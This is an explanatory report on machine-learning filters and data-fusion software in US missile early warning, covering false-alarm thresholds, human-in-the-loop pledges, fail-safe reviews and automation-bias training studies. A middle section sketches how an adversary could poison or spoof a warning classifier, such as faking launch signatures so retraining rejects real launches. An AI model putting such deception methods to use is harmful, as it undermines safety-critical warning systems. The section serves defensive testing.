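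Crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to the Space Force news release *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Anita McCorvey, whose team maintains systems for the infrared warning satellites, proposed using machine learning to remove most of the false tracks. Her idea won $3 million in an internal competition in 2022, and the contractor Northrop Grumman went on to develop the software. In January 2024, John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the military technology publication C4ISRNET that better sensors add to the problem because they also pick up more things that are not missiles.

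A proof-of-concept study used more than 100,000 real and false tracks. Sodders reports that its method could remove 80% of the false tracks without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated product page, gives a figure of 70%, which would leave operators with one and a half times as many false tracks as an 80% cut.

The strength of the claim about real events depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, which Sodders does not report. If the mix matched what crews usually see, about 83 were real, and a filter that kept all of them could still discard up to 3.5% of real events, at 95% confidence. If half the tracks were real, that limit would be about 0.006%. The claim is also weaker if the developers tested the filter on tracks used to train it, because classifiers usually do better on their training examples.

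Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the Space Force expected to accept the software by March 2025 and that operational use would start that year. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced that operational use has begun.

On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software for FORGE, a new ground system for the current infrared satellites and their successors, according to Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation. The software's maker, SciTec (2025), says it uses machine learning throughout and is "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system". Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command, which managed the purchase, both mention better speed and accuracy but not machine learning. None of the three gives an accuracy figure.

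SciTec may mean that the software is better at telling missiles from clutter, or only that it accepts fainter signals, which would also cause more false alarms. Readers would need both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate to know which.

Horowitz and his colleagues predicted in 2019 that AI in nuclear systems would probably follow fixed rules, because a failure could be so serious. Hruby and Miller (2021) cite that prediction in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington. If SciTec's description is accurate, AI in missile warning already does more than follow fixed rules.

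### From a hot spot to a score

A false-track filter is a classifier, a program that sorts things into groups. It measures the features of a track that other software has built from successive detections of heat. Sodders mentions dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude, and Stengel adds shape. A classifier can also use the infrared signature, which is how bright the heat source is and how that brightness changes as the engines burn. A missile climbs and speeds up for several minutes, whereas a wildfire stays in place and a glint of sunlight may vanish in seconds.

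Northrop has not published its algorithm, but a simple classifier would give each feature a weight and turn the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁ × speed + w₂ × altitude + …

Developers train the filter on archived tracks that people have labelled as real or false. The training program adjusts the filter's weights until real tracks tend to score near 1 and false ones near 0. The developers then choose a threshold, and the filter treats any track that scores below it as false.

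A higher threshold shows operators fewer false tracks but misses more missiles. The following illustration assumes 1,200 false tracks for each real one and a good classifier, with a sensitivity of 4 on d′, the measure used in the vigilance experiments.

| Share of false tracks removed | False tracks left for each real event | Real events wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 360 | About 1 in 3,900 |
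| 80% | 240 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 95% | 60 | About 1 in 110 |
| 99% | 12 | About 1 in 21 |

Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many missed missiles are acceptable, even if the choice looks technical. A manager worried mainly about overworked crews might choose 95%, while a commander worried mainly about a surprise attack might not want to go above 70%.

The scores can mislead operators. Suppose developers train the classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and nine in ten of those that score 0.9 are real. In service, where false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to one, fewer than 1% of the tracks with that score would be real. Developers can correct for the difference, but an operator who sees "90%" on a screen cannot tell whether they have.

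It is also unclear what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events presented to operators. Stengel instead described software that would mark a track as probably not a missile but still show it to an operator, who would decide. If the filter hides a real missile, the result is an omission error that no operator could have avoided by being more alert. If the filter only marks the track, the operator saves time by looking at it less carefully, which is how complacency starts. A military could reduce both problems by moving rejected tracks from the main screen to another one and assigning somebody to look through them.

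### No attacks to learn from

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile at the United States, so the real tracks in the archive must come from events such as tests, space launches and regional wars. For a single missile this may not matter much, because an engine burns much the same way whether or not the launch is a test. Hruby and Miller write that data on launch signatures exist, and that developers can fill gaps for newer or less tested missiles by modelling the physics of rocket combustion. They consider failures of the warning system itself a harder problem. These are rare, so developers would have to simulate many of the examples and take great care to make them complete and accurate.

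A mass attack would also differ from any set of single launches. Hundreds of plumes might appear close together and their tracks might cross, while the attacker jammed or blinded some of the sensors. Anyone simulating such an attack has to guess these details. If the guesses are wrong, the classifier may fail suddenly and badly, which Hruby and Miller call "brittle failure".

Missile defence relies on some of the same satellites and has struggled to keep its simulations up to date. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System*, which covers the 2025 fiscal year, reports that adversaries are developing missiles faster than the Pentagon can build test targets and computer models of them, as the office has warned since 2021. Tests have also included too few kinds of countermeasure and electronic attack. The Missile Defense Agency stopped funding a simulation of the whole system in fiscal 2024, and DOT&E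 thinks nobody can fully assess the system without one. These criticisms concern shooting missiles down, but a missile-warning classifier trained on the same models of enemy missiles would have the same gaps.

Training on simulated attacks has another drawback. A classifier trained on test scenarios would probably have given a very high score to the simulated mass attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979. If it received only the finished tracks, it could not have checked them against the sensors, as the officers did.

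New satellites will make some of the old data less useful. Space Operations Command says FORGE is meant to handle satellites in low orbits as well as high ones. A wildfire stays in one place in the view of a satellite whose high orbit keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, but it sweeps across the view of a satellite in low orbit. A classifier would therefore have to correct for the satellite's motion or be retrained to tell fires from missiles.

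### How an enemy could deceive a classifier

Hruby and Miller describe two ways of attacking machine learning. In data poisoning, an attacker gets misleading examples into the training data. In spoofing, the attacker gives a trained system an input designed to cause a mistake, such as a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice.

A country might be able to poison a warning classifier without using a spy. Stengel said that Northrop would add other countries' new weapons to the training as they appeared. Suppose a country repeatedly burned rocket fuel on the ground in a way that resembled the first seconds of a launch. Analysts would correctly label the tracks as false, but after the next round of training the filter might also reject a real launch that began the same way. The country could also try spoofing, either by changing how its missiles accelerate so that they looked more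 like clutter, or by setting off many heat sources at once so that operators had too much to check.

Either method would be a gamble in a nuclear attack. The attacker could not see the classifier's scores and would learn whether the deception had worked only after launching, when American radars might be about to detect the missiles anyway. Deception is more practical in a regional war, where an attacker can fire one altered missile and watch whether the defenders take shelter.

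Hruby and Miller want testers to try poisoning and spoofing the software before the military uses it, and to keep checking it afterwards. In 2021 they thought methods for testing AI systems were still at a very early stage.

### Clutter, faulty sensors and intent

Agahi suggests that, besides filtering clutter, software could help a warning crew by comparing a suspected launch with known infrared signatures and looking for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate a fault. She treats judging whether a launch is a threat as a separate problem.

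| Task | What the software can learn from | Main benefit to operators |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering clutter | Many thousands of labelled tracks | Less repetitive watching |
| Spotting faulty sensors | Plenty of normal readings but few failures | A reason to doubt an alarm |
| Judging intent | No nuclear attacks and few close calls | Reminders of relevant facts |

Tired operators probably gain the most from the filter. In Lim and Dinges's review, lost sleep impaired simple attention far more than reasoning, and going through hundreds of false tracks mostly takes attention. But the filter might leave so few tracks that the operator's attention wanders between them.

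Fault detection would save less time but might prevent worse mistakes. A program can learn what normal readings look like and flag anything unusual, so it does not need examples of every possible fault. It would help a rested crew as much as a tired one, since neither can see that a radio query system is displaying old data, as happened on the Gettysburg. Fault detection does not have to use machine learning, since the message check that NORAD added after June 1980 was ordinary software.

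Software is least useful for judging intent. It can calculate that a missile will land in Alaska, but infrared data does not show why the missile was launched. Petrov could not have confirmed his guess about the size of an American first strike from any archive of missile tracks.

### One picture from many sources

The Pentagon now wants software that also draws on intelligence. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, issued a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software must combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports, and produce alerts with confidence scores. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the problem as one of fast objects, short timelines and unclear data.

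DIU requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, but it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. Companies can improve their chances by showing that they have tested their models on realistic cases, but proposals are not required to include this. They will demonstrate the software in an unclassified setting, which presumably rules out the most realistic data on foreign missiles. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a production contract without another competition.

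Combining sources can help a crew, since a faint heat signal and a faint radar echo in the same place are more convincing together than either is alone. But two sensors are valuable because each is an independent check on the other, and combining their data can hide that check. An operator who sees only a single confidence score cannot tell whether the satellite and the radar agree or whether one produced a strong signal while the other detected nothing.

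Adding intelligence reports to warning software creates a risk of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that sensor data alone give a 0.1% chance of an attack, and that reports of a crisis multiply the odds by ten. Software that uses both would report about 1%. A commander who knew about the crisis, but not that the software had already allowed for it, might multiply the odds by ten again and arrive at about 9%.

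DIU requires "transparent reasoning" and a record of where the data came from. Either could prevent these mistakes if the operator has time to use it. The most useful display might show the satellite evidence, radar evidence and intelligence separately, with the combined score available afterwards.

### Lighter work or smaller crews

Makers of this software often describe operators as overloaded. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) warns of information overload even among the most experienced operators and promises to reduce "cognitive burnout". Peck also calls operators "overworked". Lockheed sells software meant to solve this problem, so its description needs independent support, and there is little. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that surveys are often the only way to measure the workload, fatigue and frustration of people using military systems.

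The Space Force's figures also leave the size of the workload uncertain. If the 6,500 monthly events include false alarms, a crew on an eight-hour shift sees about 72 events, or one every seven minutes. An 80% cut would reduce that to about one every half-hour. But at 1,200 false alarms for each real event, only five or so of the 6,500 would be real. Hayes, however, reports six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift. If each of those came with 1,200 false tracks, a false track would appear every one to four seconds, too many for people to examine. The two releases must be counting different things, or older software must already remove most of the clutter. Nobody can calculate from these figures how many hours of work the filter would save.

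None of these makers or officials proposes smaller warning crews. McCorvey said she wanted to reduce what operators have to read and evaluate "so that all they have to do is make the final decision". Stengel said he had never heard of replacing the human in such work, and that his software was "all about assisting".

The exception comes from missile defence. In SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025), Patrick Biltgen, who works on space AI at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, calls the human "the weak point in the loop" and says a fully automatic mode may sometimes be necessary. He was talking about Golden Dome, a planned American system for shooting down missiles, which may have to launch an interceptor before anyone can discuss the decision. A mistaken launch wastes an interceptor or, at worst, hits the wrong object. The argument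 is much weaker for a crew whose mistake could contribute to a nuclear launch.

DIU's plan allows both approaches. DIU asks for alerts that could support an analyst who approves each step, a person who supervises and can intervene, or an automated process. That may only reflect the range of jobs DIU has in mind, which include tracking objects in space.

A lighter workload can still lead to a smaller crew later. If a filter saves a crew two hours a shift, its commander can use them to check alarms against raw data, or a budget office can decide that the crew is too large. McCorvey's version of the job also carries a risk for the operators who remain, because people who make only the final decision get little practice reading the evidence. The West Point cadets' results suggest that skill at the task may protect people from a machine's wrong advice.

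### What governments have promised

Hruby and Miller recommended in 2021 that nuclear-armed states declare what role human operators would keep. Several governments have since made statements about human control, but only some of those statements cover warning.

The American pledge is the broadest. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy, commits the government to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" should include a warning of attack. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain's own 2022 policy on military AI is narrower. It commits the government to ensuring that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", which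 covers the weapons but not necessarily the evidence leaders act on.

China's commitment is narrower too. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not mention early warning, so a country could honour it while software alone decided what its leaders saw. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then.

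| Country | Human control of launch decisions | Human involvement in warning |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, through "informing" |
| Britain | Yes | Yes in the joint paper, not in its own AI policy |
| France | Yes | Yes, in the joint paper |
| China | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Russia | No comparable pledge by late 2024 | No comparable pledge by late 2024 |

Even the American wording leaves open whether the pledge covers a false-track filter that hides a track, which could determine whether the President hears of an attack. If the government considers it enough that a person approves every warning that goes out, the pledge would protect the country only against false alarms, since nobody approves the warnings that the software prevents. A clearer pledge would bar software from hiding a track that could be an attack unless a person can retrieve it.

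The pledges also don't require that the person be rested or trained, or have independent evidence. A single exhausted operator who accepted every alert would satisfy the words "human in the loop". Other governments also can't inspect the software to see whether a country has kept its pledge. The pledges are still useful inside each government, because an official who objects to an automated system can point to them.

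### The case for fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for ways a nuclear system could cause an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. The United States held one in the early 1990s, under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and in 2021 Congress ordered another that was to include warning systems. Hruby and Miller recommend research on fail-safe protocols specifically for AI, and recommend publishing it openly unless that would endanger national security.

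Older software can fail too, as the 46-cent chip showed, so a special review for AI needs some justification. One reason is that retraining can change how a classifier treats a track without anyone rewriting a rule, so the change is hard to find by reading the code. Another is that developers might train the satellite's software and the radar's software on the same simulated attacks, so two sensors that rely on different physics could make the same mistake. A third is that SciTec delivers improvements continuously, so a crew may have learned when to doubt a version of the software that it no longer uses.

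Reviewers would need to look for missed attacks as well as false alarms, and ordinary spot checks would find few of them. If the filter removes 80% of roughly 6,500 tracks, it discards about 5,200 a month. If one of those were a missile, a reviewer who examined 100 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding it. It would be better to test the filter with simulated tracks from unfamiliar kinds of missile. If it kept all 60 of 60 such tracks, reviewers could be 95% confident that it would discard fewer than about 5% of similar tracks. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 tracks, all of them kept. The tests should use a separate copy of the system, because test data entered the live system twice in March 1980.

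The review should also include operators. Reviewers could give a crew a wrong alert at the end of a night shift and see whether anyone telephoned a radar site. They could also switch the filter off and see whether the crew could still cope, since the Berlin students struggled most when they lost their aid after a night without sleep.

Ordinary testing may not be enough. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's conclusion that cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, have raised the chance of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not identify a case of this. But such a shortfall could easily go unnoticed in a warning classifier, because a filter that wrongly hides one kind of missile would appear to work until that kind was launched.

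Publishing the weaknesses found in a review would help an enemy, so much of the work would have to stay secret, and outsiders would have to trust the reviewers. A full review after every update would also delay improvements, including fixes for known faults. The Space Force could limit the delay by automatically repeating a fixed set of tests after each update, and calling in independent reviewers when the training data change substantially or when software becomes able to hide tracks that operators used to see.

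## Training against automation bias in experiments and in service

Horowitz expects militaries to train early-warning operators against automation bias, but psychologists disagree about whether such training works. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. In 2008, however, Manzey's laboratory in Berlin had reported that one kind of training made people check a machine more carefully.

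Both conclusions can be right, because training may reduce a bias without preventing it. If training cut the share of false attack warnings that a crew accepts from 20% to 5%, the crew would be much safer but still biased. The pessimistic view also fits some kinds of training better than others. Telling people to be careful often fails, as it did with the rested students in the sleep experiment and the airline pilots in the engine-fire simulation. Skitka had more success teaching people about automation bias itself. The Berlin researchers tried letting trainees see the machine fail.

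### Learning from a machine's mistakes

In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid give a few wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could make mistakes. In the test, the people who had seen the aid fail checked more of the data behind each diagnosis before accepting it.

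The experiment is weaker evidence about errors than about checking. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants, only five people, followed a wrong diagnosis during the test. If the two groups were the same size, chance alone would split five people between them four to one or more unevenly about a third of the time. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that this training could reduce the risk of such errors but might not remove it.

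The same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported on training with a different failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one for ignoring instructions. The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid and were all told that it could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to signal two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had caught.

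The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid announced and diagnosed the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Only heard that the aid could fail | Had seen it miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
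| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors, but only at the first miss. By the second, the other group had caught up, presumably because they had just watched the aid fail. The training is still useful for early warning because the first attack that the software misses might be the only one, so it is much better for an operator to first see the software fail in a simulator.

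The percentages for the first miss match 8 out of 10 people and 2 out of 11, so data from two students seem to be missing. Even if both had noticed the fault, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

The training did not reduce commission errors. By the end of the test every student had seen the aid miss two faults, yet about three-quarters of each group still accepted its wrong diagnosis. Students who rejected it had checked 89% of the relevant data on the earlier faults, while those who accepted it had checked 49%. Students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

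### First and second failures

A larger experiment tested whether seeing one wrong diagnosis protects people from being misled by a later one. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students an aid that diagnosed faults and, with the student's approval, repaired them. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

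| Correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one | Followed it with no earlier failure | Followed it after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The result is encouraging but needs repeating, because a difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time even if the earlier failure had no effect.

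The early failure also changed behaviour for longer than it changed trust. Among the students who worked through the longer run, those who had seen a failure trusted the aid much less at first, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they checked nearly everything throughout, opening 97% of the relevant readings compared with 92% in the other group, and took no measurably longer to do it. A military that surveyed its operators' trust a few months after training might wrongly conclude that the lesson had worn off.

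A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. Six students followed the wrong advice after 5 correct diagnoses, and five students did so after 20. This counts against the simple theory that each success makes people a little more complacent. However, a busy warning crew can see 20 correctly labelled launches in one shift, so the experiment cannot rule out complacency that builds over months.

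Some errors happened despite complete checking. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of these five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing".

An instructor who checked only which screens trainees opened would have passed those four students. It would be safer to make trainees state what a reading shows and whether it fits the software's conclusion. In a warning centre, an operator might have to say "no plume visible on the second satellite" before confirming an alarm, instead of just ticking a box marked "second satellite checked".

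Among students who had never seen a wrong diagnosis, about 74% accepted one in the 2008 experiment and 20% in the 2010 experiment. That gap is bigger than the effect of failure training on the acceptance of wrong diagnoses in either experiment. The 2010 experiment used a revised simulation and a different version of the aid, which may explain much of the gap, but it also admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand. If that selection mattered, a military might gain more from making sure operators can do the job unaided than from adding a few machine failures to their training.

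### Why it matters which failure trainees practise

In a study published in 2016, Juergen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar task. One group used a fully reliable aid, another one that sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and a third one that sometimes missed them. A week later, everyone spent three hours with an aid that failed in both ways.

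People who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The groups differed in how much they trusted the aid after training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

A likely explanation is that people learn about each of a machine's functions separately. Suppose a trainee sees ten faults, and the aid misses two and correctly diagnoses the other eight. The trainee has good evidence that a fault can occur without an alarm, but has also seen that every diagnosis was correct. The trainee can reasonably watch the gauges more closely between alarms and still accept the next diagnosis. The trainee may even trust it more, because an alarm seems especially believable when it comes from a machine that gives too few.

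Psychologists who study simple alarms similarly distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Bahner and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether the two are fully independent, and that a 1996 experiment found distrust spreading from one function of a system to another. The Berlin results better fit the idea that people learn the two separately. People who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not look around more when the aid was silent, and people who had practised with misses did the opposite.

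| Failure practised | What trainees should learn | Error that should fall | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine misses a real event | Keep looking when there is no alarm | Omission | First miss overlooked by 18% instead of 80% |
| The machine mislabels a real event | Test the label before accepting it | Commission | Wrong label accepted by 5% instead of 20% |
| The machine reports an event that is not happening | Ask whether anything has happened at all | Confirming a false alarm | Not tested in these experiments |

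The last row shows a serious gap, because none of these four experiments trained people to recognise a false alarm, the machine failure that matters most in nuclear warning. Rejecting a false attack is probably closer to rejecting a wrong diagnosis than to noticing a missed fault, since in both cases the operator has to doubt the machine's output. But the simulated cabin always had a real fault to find.

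The lessons might apply even more narrowly than the table suggests. A crew that has practised with sunlight glinting off clouds could still believe a false report of 200 missiles caused by a broken chip, because recognising the glint takes knowledge of the sensor, while catching the chip's error requires comparing the display with the data behind it. Training designers would therefore need to list the ways each part of the system can fail and cover as many as possible.

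It is also unknown how long the benefit lasts. Sauer and his colleagues waited a week before testing people, but an operator might first see a convincing false attack years after training. All the participants were new to the task, so the experiments cannot show how a few failures would affect somebody who has watched the same software work for five years.

### How missile-warning crews train

American missile-warning crews train on simulators, where they work through their checklists against the clock as instructors present launches and equipment faults. New operators must pass an evaluation before their commander certifies them to stand watch, and they return to the simulator for regular practice. This makes them better prepared than the students in Berlin, but whether it protects them against automation bias depends on which faults the instructors choose.

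Drills in which the screen goes blank train a crew to work without the software, but not to doubt software that seems to be working. To train that doubt, the simulator has to show a believable attack with clues that it is false, such as a radar that should have detected the missiles but has not. The crew should have to find those clues by making a telephone call or opening another display, as they would on a real watch.

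Certification is also weak evidence about rare errors. A crew that rejects all three false attacks in an evaluation could still accept as many as 63% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Pooling results from many crews gives a tighter estimate of the average. If 60 crews each rejected three out of three, evaluators could be confident that crews on average accept fewer than about 2% of false attacks like those in the test. A service could collect these figures from sessions it already runs if it recorded what each crew decided and why. No such figures appear to be public.

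Expectations are harder to simulate. A crew in a simulator knows that something is about to happen, and after a few sessions it may learn that an alarm usually means an attack, though on a real watch an alarm has never meant a nuclear attack. War on the Rocks' call for training in surprise addresses part of this problem, since operators who have only faced simulated attacks at scheduled times have not practised being startled.

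Warning centers could insert fake attacks into ordinary shifts. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures what they miss. On a live warning system, this would recreate the conditions of November 1979. It would be safer to send a crew to a separate simulator without notice in the middle of a night shift, while another crew took over the real screens. This would test tired operators without showing false missiles to anyone who could alert the bombers.

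### West Point's teaching about AI

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, including those who study English or politics. Kahn and colleagues cite the academy's description of this training, in which cadets learn to work with AI tools and to question them. The academy wants cadets to develop "justified confidence", or calibration, and it made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024-2025 academic year.

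The cadets had received this teaching and followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but the survey did not compare them with cadets who had not received it. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it indicates what wider training could achieve. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches and people later in their careers.

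A more basic limit for early warning is that West Point educates future Army officers, while the Space Force runs the missile-warning satellites and many of its operators are enlisted. A general course can explain why a classifier fails on unfamiliar data, but it cannot teach an operator at Buckley what such a failure looks like on the screen there, which is probably more useful to know during an alarm. General teaching may still help the officers who buy the software, write the checklists and decide how long crews practise.

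### What the rules require

Several official texts deal with operator training, but only one of them clearly covers early warning.

| Text | Covers early-warning software? | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Probably not, unless it is part of a weapon | Training in what a system can and cannot do | 2023 version, with a revision due by 3 September 2026 |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Yes | Training that reduces automation bias | Not legally binding; nearly 60 states by October 2024 |
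| UN expert group's draft | No, it concerns autonomous weapons | Measures against automation bias | Draft of May 2025; wider talks continue |

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive calls for training that helps operators and commanders understand a system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. This would apply to Patriot or Aegis. A program that only filters satellite data for a warning crew is not a weapon, so its makers could probably field it without meeting the directive's requirements.

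The 2023 text may already be out of date. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and required it to review the policy every year. The memorandum as a whole is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and it reverses several earlier oversight requirements. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, the revision is supposed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that it could shorten testing and make it harder for operators to exercise judgment.

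Shorter testing would weaken training even if the training rules stayed the same, because instructors can only teach the failures that somebody has found. Before 2003, Patriot's testers had discovered that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, but nobody told the crews. With less testing, they might not have discovered the problem at all. But a yearly review could keep training closer to the current software than a directive that goes a decade between updates, if reviewers used it for that purpose.

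The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to what a warning crew needs. Under one provision, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This covers the officers who receive a warning as well as the crew that produces it. But the declaration is only a political commitment, and China and Russia, two of the countries whose early-warning errors would be most dangerous, had not joined it by October 2024.

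The UN text comes from a group of government experts working under a treaty on conventional weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a draft dated 12 May 2025. That draft, in a passage Kahn and colleagues quote, calls on states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It refers to measures in general, so a government could try to comply through design alone.

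That draft has no legal force. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and the report's wording may differ from the draft's. On 21 November governments agreed to continue talks, aiming to regulate these weapons by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes an agreement that was weakened after opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, and that left open whether any rules would be binding. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states wanted a binding treaty.

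A government can comply with any of these texts without making its operators less biased. In the 2008 experiment, the warning-only group heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. That warning would partly satisfy a rule that operators must understand a system's limitations, yet 80% of the group overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. A better rule would require a service to measure how often its trained crews accept wrong output and reject correct output, and to change the training if the results are poor.

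### Time, skill and too much suspicion

Adding machine failures to existing training takes little extra work. The Berlin researchers made the aid miss two of the ten faults that students were going to practise with anyway. Covering many kinds of failure, and repeating them often enough for people to remember, would take more. Instructors would need new scenarios after every major software update, and crews would need more hours in the simulator. If a commander took those hours from crews' time off, training meant to make operators trust the machine less would also make them more tired.

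Practice with an aid can also reduce practice without one. Manzey and colleagues had 56 students manage faults by hand or with one of three aids. When the aids were taken away, the students who had used the most automated one had trouble returning to manual work. An operator in that position might correctly suspect a software error but be unable to work out the correct answer.

This also limits what the failure experiments can show. Everyone in the 2008 and 2010 Berlin studies learned to diagnose faults by hand before using the aid, so when they doubted it, they knew what to do next. A military service that taught people to use the software from their first day could not expect failure training to work as well. Patriot's crews before 2003 had learned set procedures, and training them to doubt the system might only have made them hesitate.

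Training can also teach operators to reject good advice. Trainees who see the software fail on two faults out of ten may expect it to fail that often in service, where the true rate could be one in thousands. Instructors can tell them the true rate, but trainees who have just been embarrassed by trusting the software may not believe it.

An evaluation can easily miss the difference between learning to check warnings and learning to distrust the software. Suppose two crews each face 20 real and 20 false attack warnings in a simulator, and both reject 18 of the false ones. The crew that has learned to check rejects one real warning, while the crew that has learned to distrust the software rejects nine. A test made up entirely of false attacks would give both crews the same score. On d′, the measure of sensitivity used in the vigilance experiments, the first crew scores 2.9 and the second 1.4.

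The 2010 experiment gives some reassurance, because students who had seen a failure responded by checking more. However, Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how often these students rejected correct diagnoses. Kahn and colleagues think that militaries may need different methods to reduce automation bias and algorithm aversion, since reducing one does not automatically reduce the other. Their figures for aversion are hard to interpret, but the advice is sensible. A trainer could follow each session of machine failures with one in which the software is right and the operator's first impression is wrong.

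### Asking for the operator's judgment first

In their 2024 report, Kahn and colleagues divide the causes of automation bias among users, technical design and organisations. Training is meant to change the users, and it can do little about a bad display or an order to fire quickly. A military can also change what the operator sees.

The software could hide its label until the operator has recorded "missile", "not a missile" or "unsure", which would keep the label from anchoring the operator. If the two then disagreed, the crew would know that the alarm needed a closer look. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asks for their own answer first. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation did, but people liked them less.

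Operators who dislike a safeguard may find ways around it, for example by recording "unsure" every time. People can also become attached to an answer after writing it down, which would make them slower to accept a correction. Many civilians in the aircraft task probably kept a wrong first answer when the algorithm gave them the right one. A first judgment that took 30 seconds would also use a sixth of a NORAD crew's three minutes.

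The software could avoid the delay by hiding its label only for ordinary launches. If it hid the label for one launch in ten until the operator had judged the launch, a crew that sees six to 20 launches a shift would make between 90 and 300 unaided judgments over 150 shifts. This would help operators keep their skills, and supervisors could see whose judgment was slipping. Operators would still need the simulator to practice for attacks.

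Software can also describe the evidence without recommending a decision. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also told the pilots what to do. Both helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, but wrong information did more harm when it came with a recommendation. A later study of command-and-control decisions had a similar result.

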